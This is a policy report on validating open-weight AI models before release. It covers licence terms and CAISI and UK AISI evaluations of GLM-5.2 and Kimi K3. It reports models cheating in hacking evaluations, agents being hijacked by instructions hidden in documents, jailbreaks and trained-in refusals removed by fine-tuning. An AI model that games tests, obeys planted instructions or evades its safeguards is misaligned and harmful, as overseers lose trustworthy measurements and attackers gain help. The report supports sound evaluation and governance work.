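# Validating open AI models before release: government and consortium review, and what it means for open licences

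## What is released, and what validation before release would mean

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models are closed, meaning the companies keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. Other developers release open-weight models by posting the file on the internet for anyone to download, usually on Hugging Face, a US company's site for sharing models.

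Open-weight models used to be well behind the best closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2024 the research institute Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites a later Epoch estimate of six months to a year. When a closed model can find software vulnerabilities or help with work on pathogens, a company monitors its use. Within about a year, a comparable model may be free to download. People therefore disagree about whether anyone outside the company should check such a model before its weights are released, and whether the checker should be able to block the release.

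Supporters of validation before release, including Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, want developers to publish the weights of advanced models only if there is credible evidence that the risks are under control. Opponents want governments to leave publication unrestricted and guard against the harms instead. For example, Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that the US Congress should strengthen biosecurity controls directly.

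### What a release contains

A usable release needs both the weights and inference code, the software that loads the weights and turns a prompt into an answer. With these, anyone who has the hardware can use the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. The other components concern how the weights were made: the training code, the training data, and documentation such as a model card, a standard summary of what the model is and how it scored.

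The European Open Source AI Index, a project with Dutch research funding that grades releases, splits a release into fourteen items. It grades the base model, the product of the first and largest round of training, separately from the model that end users talk to, which has had further training. This distinction matters for testing because developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests at the later stage, so a publisher who posts both files releases two models with different safeguards.

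People disagree about how many of these parts a developer must release for a model to count as "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, sets the strictest well-known standard. Version 1.0 of its AI definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms useful, it also requires the release of the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one.

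The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI does not require publishers to release all their data. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation explains that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, and that requiring full disclosure would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Even so, few well-known models qualify. Volunteers who tested the definition found that research models such as Pythia and OLMo met it, but Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not.

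Frank thinks the strict definition misses what people use these models for. He argues that most users get the savings and the freedom to customise from the weights alone, and treat "open weight" and "open source" as the same thing. He is more or less right about misuse, because an attacker needs the weights but not the training data. But the difference is large for a reviewer, who can search the training data for dangerous material if it is available and otherwise has to infer from the model's behaviour whether any went in.

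Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a range from closed to open-source models, with open-weight models in between. Three releases from the second half of 2026 fall at different points in that range.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, and the download is 1.56 terabytes. Moonshot also released a technical report and some of its infrastructure code, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, does not list the training data. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" and not trying to pass its terms off as open source.

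On 1 December, Amazon published Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights for programming and office tasks. Amazon (2026) describes it as "a fully open-weights model", but the licence is Amazon's own and not an open-source one, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Amazon Ergo*. Among other things, Amazon forbids using the model to reconstruct its training data, which suggests that the data is not public.

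Apertus 1.5 is the most open of the three models. CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, released it with the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich on 24 July. "Fully open" here covers the training data, the code and the development process, and the licence is Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. When the European Open Source AI Index graded the first Apertus in September 2025, it found the data, the training code and weights from many stages of training online. That model had 70 billion weights, a fortieth of Kimi K3's number. One of the project's leaders says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. A validation duty that applied only to the most capable models would therefore probably exclude Apertus and cover less open ones.

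### Why publication is final

After launching a closed model, its developer can still tighten the filters, monitor use, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it. Zhang writes that developers lose all of these controls once the weights are downloadable, because users can copy, alter, host and share the model out of the developer's sight.

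The developer also loses control of the safeguards. Filters that run on its servers are not part of the released file. Refusals trained into the weights are, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them away at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened them by accident. On 2 December, one day after Ergo's release, Cornelißen reported that versions with the safeguards disabled were already circulating on Hugging Face. Using them breaches Amazon's licence. Hugging Face can delete the pages, but neither company can delete the copies on other people's disks.

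Size limits all this, but only weakly. The smallest official version of Ergo is 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight current data-centre processors, depending on the type, so almost nobody will run it at home. But people can rent such machines, and a company that owns them can serve a model to everybody else. When Willison wrote about the release of Kimi K3, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

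The permanence of released weights worries one side, but it is also a large part of what the other side values. Amazon says customers told it that open weights "put them in control of their AI", and they would not have that control if the developer could switch the model off remotely. It is hard to see how a publisher could give users this control without the permanence. After publication, a public authority can still pursue hosts, sellers and users, but a check meant to keep a dangerous model out of circulation therefore has to happen before release.

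### Two things called licensing

Both sides talk about "licensing", but they often mean different things by it. A copyright licence is the set of terms on which a publisher lets others copy, use and change its work, and it takes effect once the work is released. Every release discussed above has one. Amazon named Ergo's the "amazon-ergo-open-weight-license" and granted it without any authority's involvement. When Frank warns of a "licensing regime", he means government approval, which a developer would need before it could lawfully publish a model at all.

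Publishers put restrictions on use into copyright licences, but these are a poor private substitute for approval because the publisher has to discover the breach, find the person responsible and go to court. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban in Meta's terms. It is also unsettled whether copyright covers weights, which is why the Open Source Initiative asks for approved "terms" for them rather than a "licence".

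The same organisation leaves safety out of its open-source definition, treats government regulation as a separate issue, and reviews only legal texts, not individual AI systems. A model can therefore meet that definition without anyone having tested whether it is dangerous.

### What a validation rule has to settle

Pre-release validation means that someone other than the developer tests a model before publication, whether or not they have the power to block its release. Proposals differ mostly in the details, which determine who a rule applies to.

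According to Özcan and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and the largest of the ten most popular was about 400 times the size of the smallest. Nobody could test them all, so a rule needs a threshold for which models must be submitted. Size is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, but somebody would have to test a model to find out whether it needs testing.

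Validation also depends on what access the developer gives the evaluator. An evaluator can fairly test a closed model through the same online access that customers get. With an open-weight model, that test would miss what downloaders can do, since they will have the weights without the developer's filters and can retrain them. The evaluator needs the weights too, so the developer has to trust the evaluator with a file it has not yet published.

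The tests mostly concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang lists three methods: automated question sets, experts who attack the model by hand, and trials that measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Many evaluators then ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what is already available. The question is sensible, but each capable open-weight model released raises the baseline, so the next one of equal strength looks harmless by comparison.

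Developers mostly decide for themselves what follows a bad result, under published policies of the form "if the model can do this, we will take that precaution". They may admit only verified users, or withhold the model from the public, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. They may also take no precaution. Zhang reports that before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it concluded in its own assessment that the release could add new biological risk. OpenAI released them anyway. A regulator might have made the same choice, but OpenAI didn't need anyone else's approval. Open-weight developers also have fewer ways to respond when a model fails. They cannot add a filter and launch a week later, so they have to retrain the model, limit who gets the file, or keep the weights and sell access.

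Finally, a model can change between review and release, as Mistral Large 4 did. The French company Mistral opened a preview of this trillion-parameter model on 6 October 2026. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the weights would follow on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities. The weights were out by 29 October, when *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the release. Mistral had trained the model further during those three weeks, and its score on one programming test rose from 28% to 41%. An approval of the 6 October version would therefore not have covered the released weights. Other people also modify models after release, so rules have to specify whether their versions count as new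 models.

### Four strengths of validation

Mistral used voluntary testing, the weakest form of validation. The company chose to invite outsiders and already had a publication date when the preview opened, which suggests that the testers' role was to advise.

Under a duty to notify, a developer must tell an authority about a model, and perhaps about its own test results, but can publish without waiting for a reply. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for developers of advanced models in the United States, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The value of this information to a government depends on how early it arrives.

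A duty to be tested goes further, because the developer has to submit the model and wait for the tests to finish. If the duty requires nothing more, the developer can still publish the model after an alarming result. The wait can still help, because an authority that learns of a new hacking ability a month before release can warn the makers of vulnerable software to fix it.

Under a duty to obtain approval, a developer may not publish a model until the authority agrees, whereas under the three weaker forms it may publish unless another law prevents it. A delay by the authority therefore blocks publication just as a refusal does. The burden of proof also moves to the developer, and current tests make it hard to meet. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but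 cannot show that it is safe. If Krueger is right, an authority that required proof of safety could not approve any advanced model. If it asked only whether testers had found a serious danger, its decision would depend on how thoroughly they had looked.

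## What open licences permit, require and disclaim

Most open-weight models come with a copyright licence, and most publishers pick a standard one instead of writing their own. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 307 had standard permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with a work. Of these, 223 used Apache 2.0 and 63 used MIT.

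Both licences are older than large language models, and their conditions concern what must accompany a copy, such as notices. Neither requires anyone to test the work or get approval before publishing it.

### MIT and Apache 2.0

The MIT licence is the most popular open-source software licence and is only 171 words long, according to *The MIT License, Line by Line* (Mitchell, 2016). The text in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* lets anyone who obtains a copy deal in the software "without restriction", including by using, changing, publishing and selling it. The only condition is that every copy must include the copyright notice and the permission notice.

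The rest is a disclaimer. The publisher provides the software "as is", accepts no liability for damage, and does not warrant that the software is of ordinary commercial quality, suits any particular purpose, or does not infringe other people's rights. The lack of a warranty against infringement matters for a model trained on web text. Chae and colleagues point out that standard licences do not cover the training data, so the data's owners may still have claims and the user carries that risk.

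The MIT licence has no patent clause, although some lawyers read an implied patent permission into words like "use" and "sell". It also has no clause on revocation, though Chae and colleagues describe open-source licences in general as irrevocable. The missing revocation clause probably matters little in practice, since a court would be reluctant to let a publisher withdraw permission from someone who had relied on it in good faith.

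*The Apache License, Version 2.0* (Apache Software Foundation, 2004) settles both points. Its copyright licence is perpetual, worldwide and irrevocable. Each contributor also licenses the patents that its own contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who sues anyone, claiming that the work infringes a patent, loses the patent licence for that work on the day of filing but keeps the copyright licence.

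Anyone who passes on an Apache-licensed work must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. They may release their modified version under different terms. A company can therefore fine-tune an Apache-licensed model and sell the result as a closed product.

Apache's disclaimers are much like MIT's, except that they do not exclude liability where the law forbids it, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Apache also makes the recipient "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using or redistributing the Work", which leaves the checking to the recipient after publication.

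Section 9 of the Apache licence comes closest to providing for validation. It lets anyone who redistributes the work sell a warranty for it, if they act in their own name and protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. A firm that had thoroughly tested a model could charge customers for such a warranty. But the licence doesn't require anyone to offer one, and the model would already be public.

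### GPL version 3

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v3* (2007) is the best-known copyleft licence, meaning that anyone who passes on a modified version must use the same licence. They must also supply the source code. Both duties apply only when someone hands over a copy, so a company that modifies a GPL-licensed model and sells access to it from its own servers has no obligations to its customers under the licence.

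The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. For a program, that is the text the programmer wrote. For a model it is hard to say, because people who fine-tune a model work directly on the weights, but someone who wanted to remove a dangerous subject from its training would need the data. The question matters under the GPL because a publisher's main duty is to supply the source code. Apache defines source code in almost the same way but doesn't require anyone to supply it.

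Chae and colleagues see a related difficulty in deciding which later works the licence covers. A fine-tuned copy is an easy case, but it is less clear whether the licence covers, for example, a new model trained on the original's outputs or a system that combines several models.

The GPL's permission is irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions. A breach ends the permission automatically, but a first-time violator who fixes the breach within 30 days of being notified regains it. People who received copies from the violator keep their rights either way. Contributors license their patents to everyone who receives the work, and recipients may not bring patent claims against others for using it. The licence disclaims warranty and liability, much as MIT and Apache do.

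Two other GPL clauses affect attempts to control use. Nobody has to accept the licence just to receive or run a copy. People who pass the work on may not add restrictions, and if they do, section 7 lets recipients remove them. If a publisher released a model under the GPL but added a ban on weapons research, the licence would let users delete that ban.

The MIT, Apache and GPL licences do not require anyone to test a model. A copyright licence is the publisher's permission to other people, so its conditions apply to them and not to the publisher. A licence could require people who modify a model to test their version before sharing it.

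Publishers' documentation only partly makes up for this. In the sample of 500, 498 models had a model card and 376 had fields about safety. Chae and colleagues found that many of these fields gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

### Why open-source licences cannot ban uses

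The Open Source Initiative approves software licences against ten criteria, the Open Source Definition. Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Criterion 6 forbids restrictions on fields of use, and the organisation's examples are business and genetic research. A licence that banned work on biological weapons would fail criterion 6, as would one that banned commercial use.

The usual defence of this rule is that a large program may combine hundreds of components, and nobody could keep track of hundreds of private lists of forbidden uses. The organisation also leaves law enforcement to governments. Under its notes on criterion 5, a licence may remind users that export controls exist and that they must obey the law, but it may not incorporate those controls itself. A use can therefore be illegal even though the licence permits it.

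The Open Source AI Definition 1.0 applies the same principle to AI systems. The GPL leaves open what counts as the preferred form for making modifications, but the Definition specifies the weights, the code and detailed information about the data together. European law has a separate definition of a free and open-source licence, which determines whether some publishers are exempt from certain duties.

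### Licences that restrict use

Of the 500 models in the sample, 106 came with an acceptable use policy. For 89 of them, the policy was part of a custom licence. The other 17 were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

OpenRAIL (open and responsible AI) licences are the main attempt at a standard licence that restricts use. The version for the image generator Stable Diffusion gives broad, irrevocable permission to use, change and share the model, much as the Apache licence does, but lists forbidden uses in an attachment. The forbidden uses include exploiting or discriminating against people, giving medical advice and making fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights.

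Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include the same restrictions as enforceable terms in their agreement with the next user. Unlike the GPL, the licence treats offering the model as an online service as sharing it, so hosts must pass on the restrictions too. The publisher also reserves the right to restrict uses that breach the licence, remotely if necessary, though it is hard to see how it could do so when the weights are on someone else's computer.

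Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 is a contract that people accept by clicking or by using the model. It includes Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids illegal activity, military use and deception, among other things. People who redistribute the model must supply a copy of the agreement and display the words "Built with Llama". Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. If a user breaches the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must delete the model.

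Meta also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Criterion 5 of the Open Source Definition rules out this kind of discrimination. The Llama licence therefore fails the definition for several reasons, only some of which concern safety.

Forbidden uses vary by publisher. In Chae and colleagues' comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek bans military use, while the Stable Diffusion licence restricts medical and legal uses. None of the licences they compared requires users to show that a modified model is safe.

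### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI based the Kimi K3 licence on the MIT licence and added commercial conditions. In 2025 it had called the licence for its previous model, Kimi K2, a modified MIT licence, with one added paragraph about branding. Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot dropped the MIT name for K3 and added a clause about hosting.

The hosting clause applies to businesses that let others use or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not just its hosting revenue. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

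The clause does not cover companies that build the model into specific features of their own products, or companies that only relay requests to models someone else hosts. The second exception probably applies to marketplaces such as OpenRouter.

The branding clause requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Its revenue threshold looks like the other clause's but is per month, so it amounts to about $240 million a year. Neither clause applies to purely internal use or to people who get the model through Moonshot or one of its certified partners.

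Moonshot's K3 licence lists no forbidden uses and only requires that use comply with applicable law. The Open Source Initiative allows a licence to remind users of the law, but this requirement goes further by making illegal use a breach of the licence. Otherwise, it resembles the MIT licence. It has no clause on patents or revocation, and its disclaimer covers the model's outputs as well as the software.

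Companies that host open models can add their own terms, so a customer who rents a model can face stricter terms than someone who downloads the weights. Databricks, a US data company, forbids its customers from using Moonshot's Kimi models, or their outputs, to build competing AI products. The Kimi K3 licence has no such ban.

### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 tried to combine a standard open-source licence with a use policy. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weights are under Apache 2.0, but people have to download them through a gate on Hugging Face. On the model's page (Swiss AI, *Apertus v1.5 8B*), downloaders click "Agree" to confirm that they have read and accepted both the Apache licence and the acceptable use policy. The developers receive their email addresses and usernames.

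The gate gives the developers a record of who agreed to the policy and a way to contact them. The developers use these contact details to send updates, and they advise everyone to download new weights at least every six months because they handle requests to delete personal data by changing later versions. This partly makes up for open-weight developers' inability to recall a model, but it depends on users choosing to replace their copies.

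The policy doesn't necessarily bind everyone who receives the model, however. In *Apertus*, a thread about the first version on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor pointed out that someone who has accepted the policy could still redistribute the unmodified model under Apache 2.0. The next recipient would have to comply only with Apache, though the redistributor might still be bound by the policy. The thread also discusses a clause in the earlier policy that required users to cover the two universities' costs if third parties brought claims over how those users used the model, which goes beyond anything in Apache.

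Xu and colleagues chose to test the model before releasing it, although the Apache licence did not require it. They reviewed every release candidate by hand, could block a release based on the results, and gave outside evaluators early access.

### Who can enforce a restriction

Normally only the copyright holder, or another party to the contract, can sue over a breach of a licence. A person harmed by a misused model, or a government worried about the misuse, must rely on some other law.

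A publisher can try to sue for copyright infringement or for breach of contract. Copyright is the stronger basis. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over free software for model railways, a US appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence can be conditions on the permission to copy. Someone who breaks such a condition may be infringing copyright, and a court can order them to stop. The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the publisher's loss, which is very small when a stranger uses a free model to write fraudulent emails.

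A contract also needs agreement. Chae and colleagues note that US courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link that users had no clear reason to notice. Alibaba has this problem with its Qwen models, which made up 96 of the 500. Its website has a usage policy, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models are under Apache 2.0.

Chae and colleagues argue that Apache would override such a policy, since section 2 grants the rights without limits on use and section 4 lists all the conditions for redistribution. They also mistakenly cite section 9 as making acceptance unnecessary. That rule is in section 9 of the GPL, while Apache's section 9 covers selling warranties. Their argument holds without that citation, at least where users have only seen the Apache licence. The Apertus developers are in a better position, because each downloader has expressly agreed to both documents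 and a court could treat the policy as a separate contract.

Because publishers can seldom detect a breach, Chae and colleagues suggest that publishers and hosts also use other measures, such as adding steps before a download, taking reports from users, and having hosts remove models with a record of misuse. These measures would probably influence careless users and companies with a reputation to protect, but a person who has already copied the weights and works anonymously can ignore them.

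Use restrictions therefore work best against people who have the least to do with the most serious dangers. Moonshot's hosting clause may well be the most effective restriction among these licences, because it applies to cloud companies that have money, publish their addresses and advertise the models they offer. A ban on weapons work is meant for people who hide what they do and already risk prison, so the threat of a civil suit from a software company does little more to deter them.

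### Whether copyright covers weights

All of these licences rest to some extent on the assumption that copyright covers model weights. Copyright protects works that humans create, including the code that programmers write, but weights are numbers produced by an automated training process. Chae and colleagues report that there is no settled precedent on whether copyright covers weights, and they think it unlikely that it does.

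If copyright does not cover weights, nobody needs a copyright licence to copy them. This would hardly affect users of MIT or Apache models, who may already do almost anything with them. Publishers who restrict use would lose much more, because they could enforce their terms only as a contract against people who had agreed to it, and not against someone who got the file from a third party without agreeing. The same would apply to the GPL's requirement to share modified versions.

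If copyright does cover weights, people who download a model with no explicit licence may have no permission to use it at all. Chae and colleagues found no explicit licence for 75 of the 500 models in their sample.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of the Apache licence for models. It would cover legal rights besides copyright, refer to models and outputs instead of source and object code, and attach a use policy. The licence would make it clearer what a user had agreed to, but it would fail criterion 6 of the Open Source Definition.

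The table compares the licences as their texts stand, whether or not a court would enforce every term.

| Licence | Testing required? | Uses restricted? | Warranty given? | Revocable? | Terms passed on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No | No | No | No clause on it | The notice stays with copies; modified versions may carry added terms |
| Apache 2.0 | No | No | No; a redistributor may sell one | No, but users who bring patent suits lose the patent licence | The licence and notices stay with copies; modified versions may have other terms |
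| GPL version 3 | No | No | No | Only after a breach, with a chance to put it right | Yes, including to modified versions |
| OpenRAIL (Stable Diffusion) | No | Yes, by a list of forbidden uses | No | No, but the publisher may restrict uses in breach | Yes, the use restrictions must go into later agreements |
| Llama 4 | No | Yes, by a use policy and limits on who may use it | No | Yes, after a breach | Yes, with a copy of the agreement |
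| Kimi K3 | No | Only unlawful use, but large hosts need a separate agreement | No | No clause on it | Yes, the notice and conditions stay with copies |
| Apertus 1.5 (Apache 2.0 and use policy) | No | Yes, for people who accept the policy | No | Not under Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 yes; the policy probably not |

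## How evaluators test an open-weight model, and what later changes undo

No common copyright licence requires a publisher to have its model tested, so independent evidence comes from people who choose to test it. Two public bodies do much of this testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government. In July 2026 CAISI published a full assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and the two bodies jointly published a shorter assessment of another, Kimi K3. CAISI had the weights of GLM-5.2, but K3's developer, Moonshot, had not yet released its weights, which limited what the evaluators could do with that model.

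### GLM-5.2, tested after release

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the model's release. CAISI had also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release on 6 November 2025, running the tests that month and publishing the results on 12 December.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers. They warn that tests through Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially for safeguards, because a host can add its own filters. They used a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its users. To check their set-up for mistakes, they repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores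 and got the same results.

The capability tests covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. For hacking, CAISI relied mainly on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of them, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 also solved 39.3% of a separate set of 285 hacking puzzles, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5.

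The models performed about equally well in mathematics, all scoring above 94% on every test. For programming, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI wrote its own programming test and kept it private so that no developer could have trained on the answers, and GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on it. This discrepancy is a good argument for outside testing, quite apart from safety. Overall, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with a closed model from December 2025.

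CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a model that works through tools such as email, by hiding instructions in a message or document. It ran GLM-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office and tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the US closed ones, though this trial used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. Resistance to hijacking protects the person running the agent but does not stop that person from using it to do harm.

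CAISI tested the safeguards by giving GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, then repeating them with public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, it worked on the attacks without refusing once. Its refusals apparently depend more on malicious wording than on the work itself. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models did. CAISI graded how complete the answers were but not whether they were correct, so these results don't show how much the model could help with a biological weapon.

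CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained-in refusals intact. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model, because the tests covered only prompting, and anyone who runs the weights can get around the refusals in other ways.

### Kimi K3, tested before release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, so the evaluators had at most a week, compared with the 30-day window of federal access in the voluntary US review. They could not stop the release, which went ahead.

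UK AISI and CAISI say they ran only some hacking tests because of how K3 was hosted. They published nothing on hijacking or biology. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks the testers assigned.

Besides ExploitBench, the evaluators used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table gives the published results. The exact ExploitBench average for the leading US models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

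| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | None reported | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Full code execution means the attacker can run any program on the target. The US companies' filters were off for these tests, so the last column shows what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get from them. For an open-weight model the two are the same, because the download contains no such filters.

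UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the complete run that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. They also note that the simulation has no active defenders, doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately designed with a path to the goal.

GLM-5.2 has two ExploitBench scores. CAISI gave it 21.4% on 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9, and the joint assessment gives it 24%. The evaluators do not explain the difference, which is larger than chance alone would usually produce, so they probably changed something in the set-up. The ranking is the same with either score, but the difference is more than a third of K3's lead over GLM-5.2, so comparing K3's score with the older figure would overstate that lead.

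Once people could run K3 themselves, Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested its own copy on three sets of tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 did well on the short technical ones. It was also the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It made progress on open-ended research into real targets but finished none of those tasks. These results fit the July ones well, so in this case a week of testing a hosted model was enough for a roughly accurate estimate of its hacking ability.

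### What the scores can support

CAISI combines a model's results into a single figure by a method called item response theory, which comes from the design of exams. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in capability multiplies the odds on every task by the same factor. On CAISI's scale, 400 points make the odds ten times as high. A model that solves a certain kind of task 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. With 400 more points, its odds are 10 to 9, a success rate of 10/19, or about 53%. The same gain would lift a 50% success rate to 91%. The Decoder describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task, which can't be right, because it would take a model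 from 50% to 500%.

The method lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests, but it assumes that one number can represent all of a model's hacking ability. That is a strong assumption for K3, whose position on the scale comes from ExploitBench alone, so UK AISI and CAISI give it a wider margin of error than the other models.

Small samples also limit the individual results. K3 achieved full code execution in none of 41 tasks. If its true success rate on such tasks were 7%, it would fail all 41 about one time in twenty, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result rules out only rates above roughly 7%. K3 did plainly worse than the leading models, which succeeded in 20 of 41, but it may still be capable of full code execution. An attacker with many targets might be content with one success in twenty attempts.

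The single complete run in ten is weaker evidence, because it is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. By the same calculation, a model that succeeds six times in ten could have a true rate as low as 26%, so the counts of complete runs hardly separate K3 from one of the best closed models. The average number of steps is better evidence because every run adds to it, including the failures.

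These margins cover only chance and assume that new tasks would be like the old ones, but all 41 ExploitBench tasks concern the same piece of software. The results also depend on how much computing the evaluators allow. According to the summaries on AISI's *Blog*, raising the usual limits changes both the measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If a model finds a shortcut to the answer, its score overstates its ability unless somebody catches the shortcut by reading the record of what the model did.

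### How far behind the open models are

Many arguments about open weights depend on how soon a downloadable model will match today's closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

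UK AISI estimated how far open models trail closed ones by matching each open model to a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, graded from novice to expert, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and because a model may get stuck there through poor planning as well as lack of hacking skill.

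The estimate may be slightly too generous to the defenders, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and says its set-up probably understates their abilities slightly. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this hardly got in the way because the evaluators asked again. The open models were also cheaper to use. At list prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The lower cost matters to an attacker who expects to fail many times.

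However, the comparison stops just before the closed models' largest advance. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, improved on their predecessors by some of the widest margins UK AISI has seen. UK AISI does not claim that open models will repeat the jump on the same timetable, and K3's results in July suggest that they had not done so after three months. UK AISI said it would test K3 in the same way once the weights were public, but its blog lists no such result through October.

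UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, because people with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

### What fine-tuning brings out

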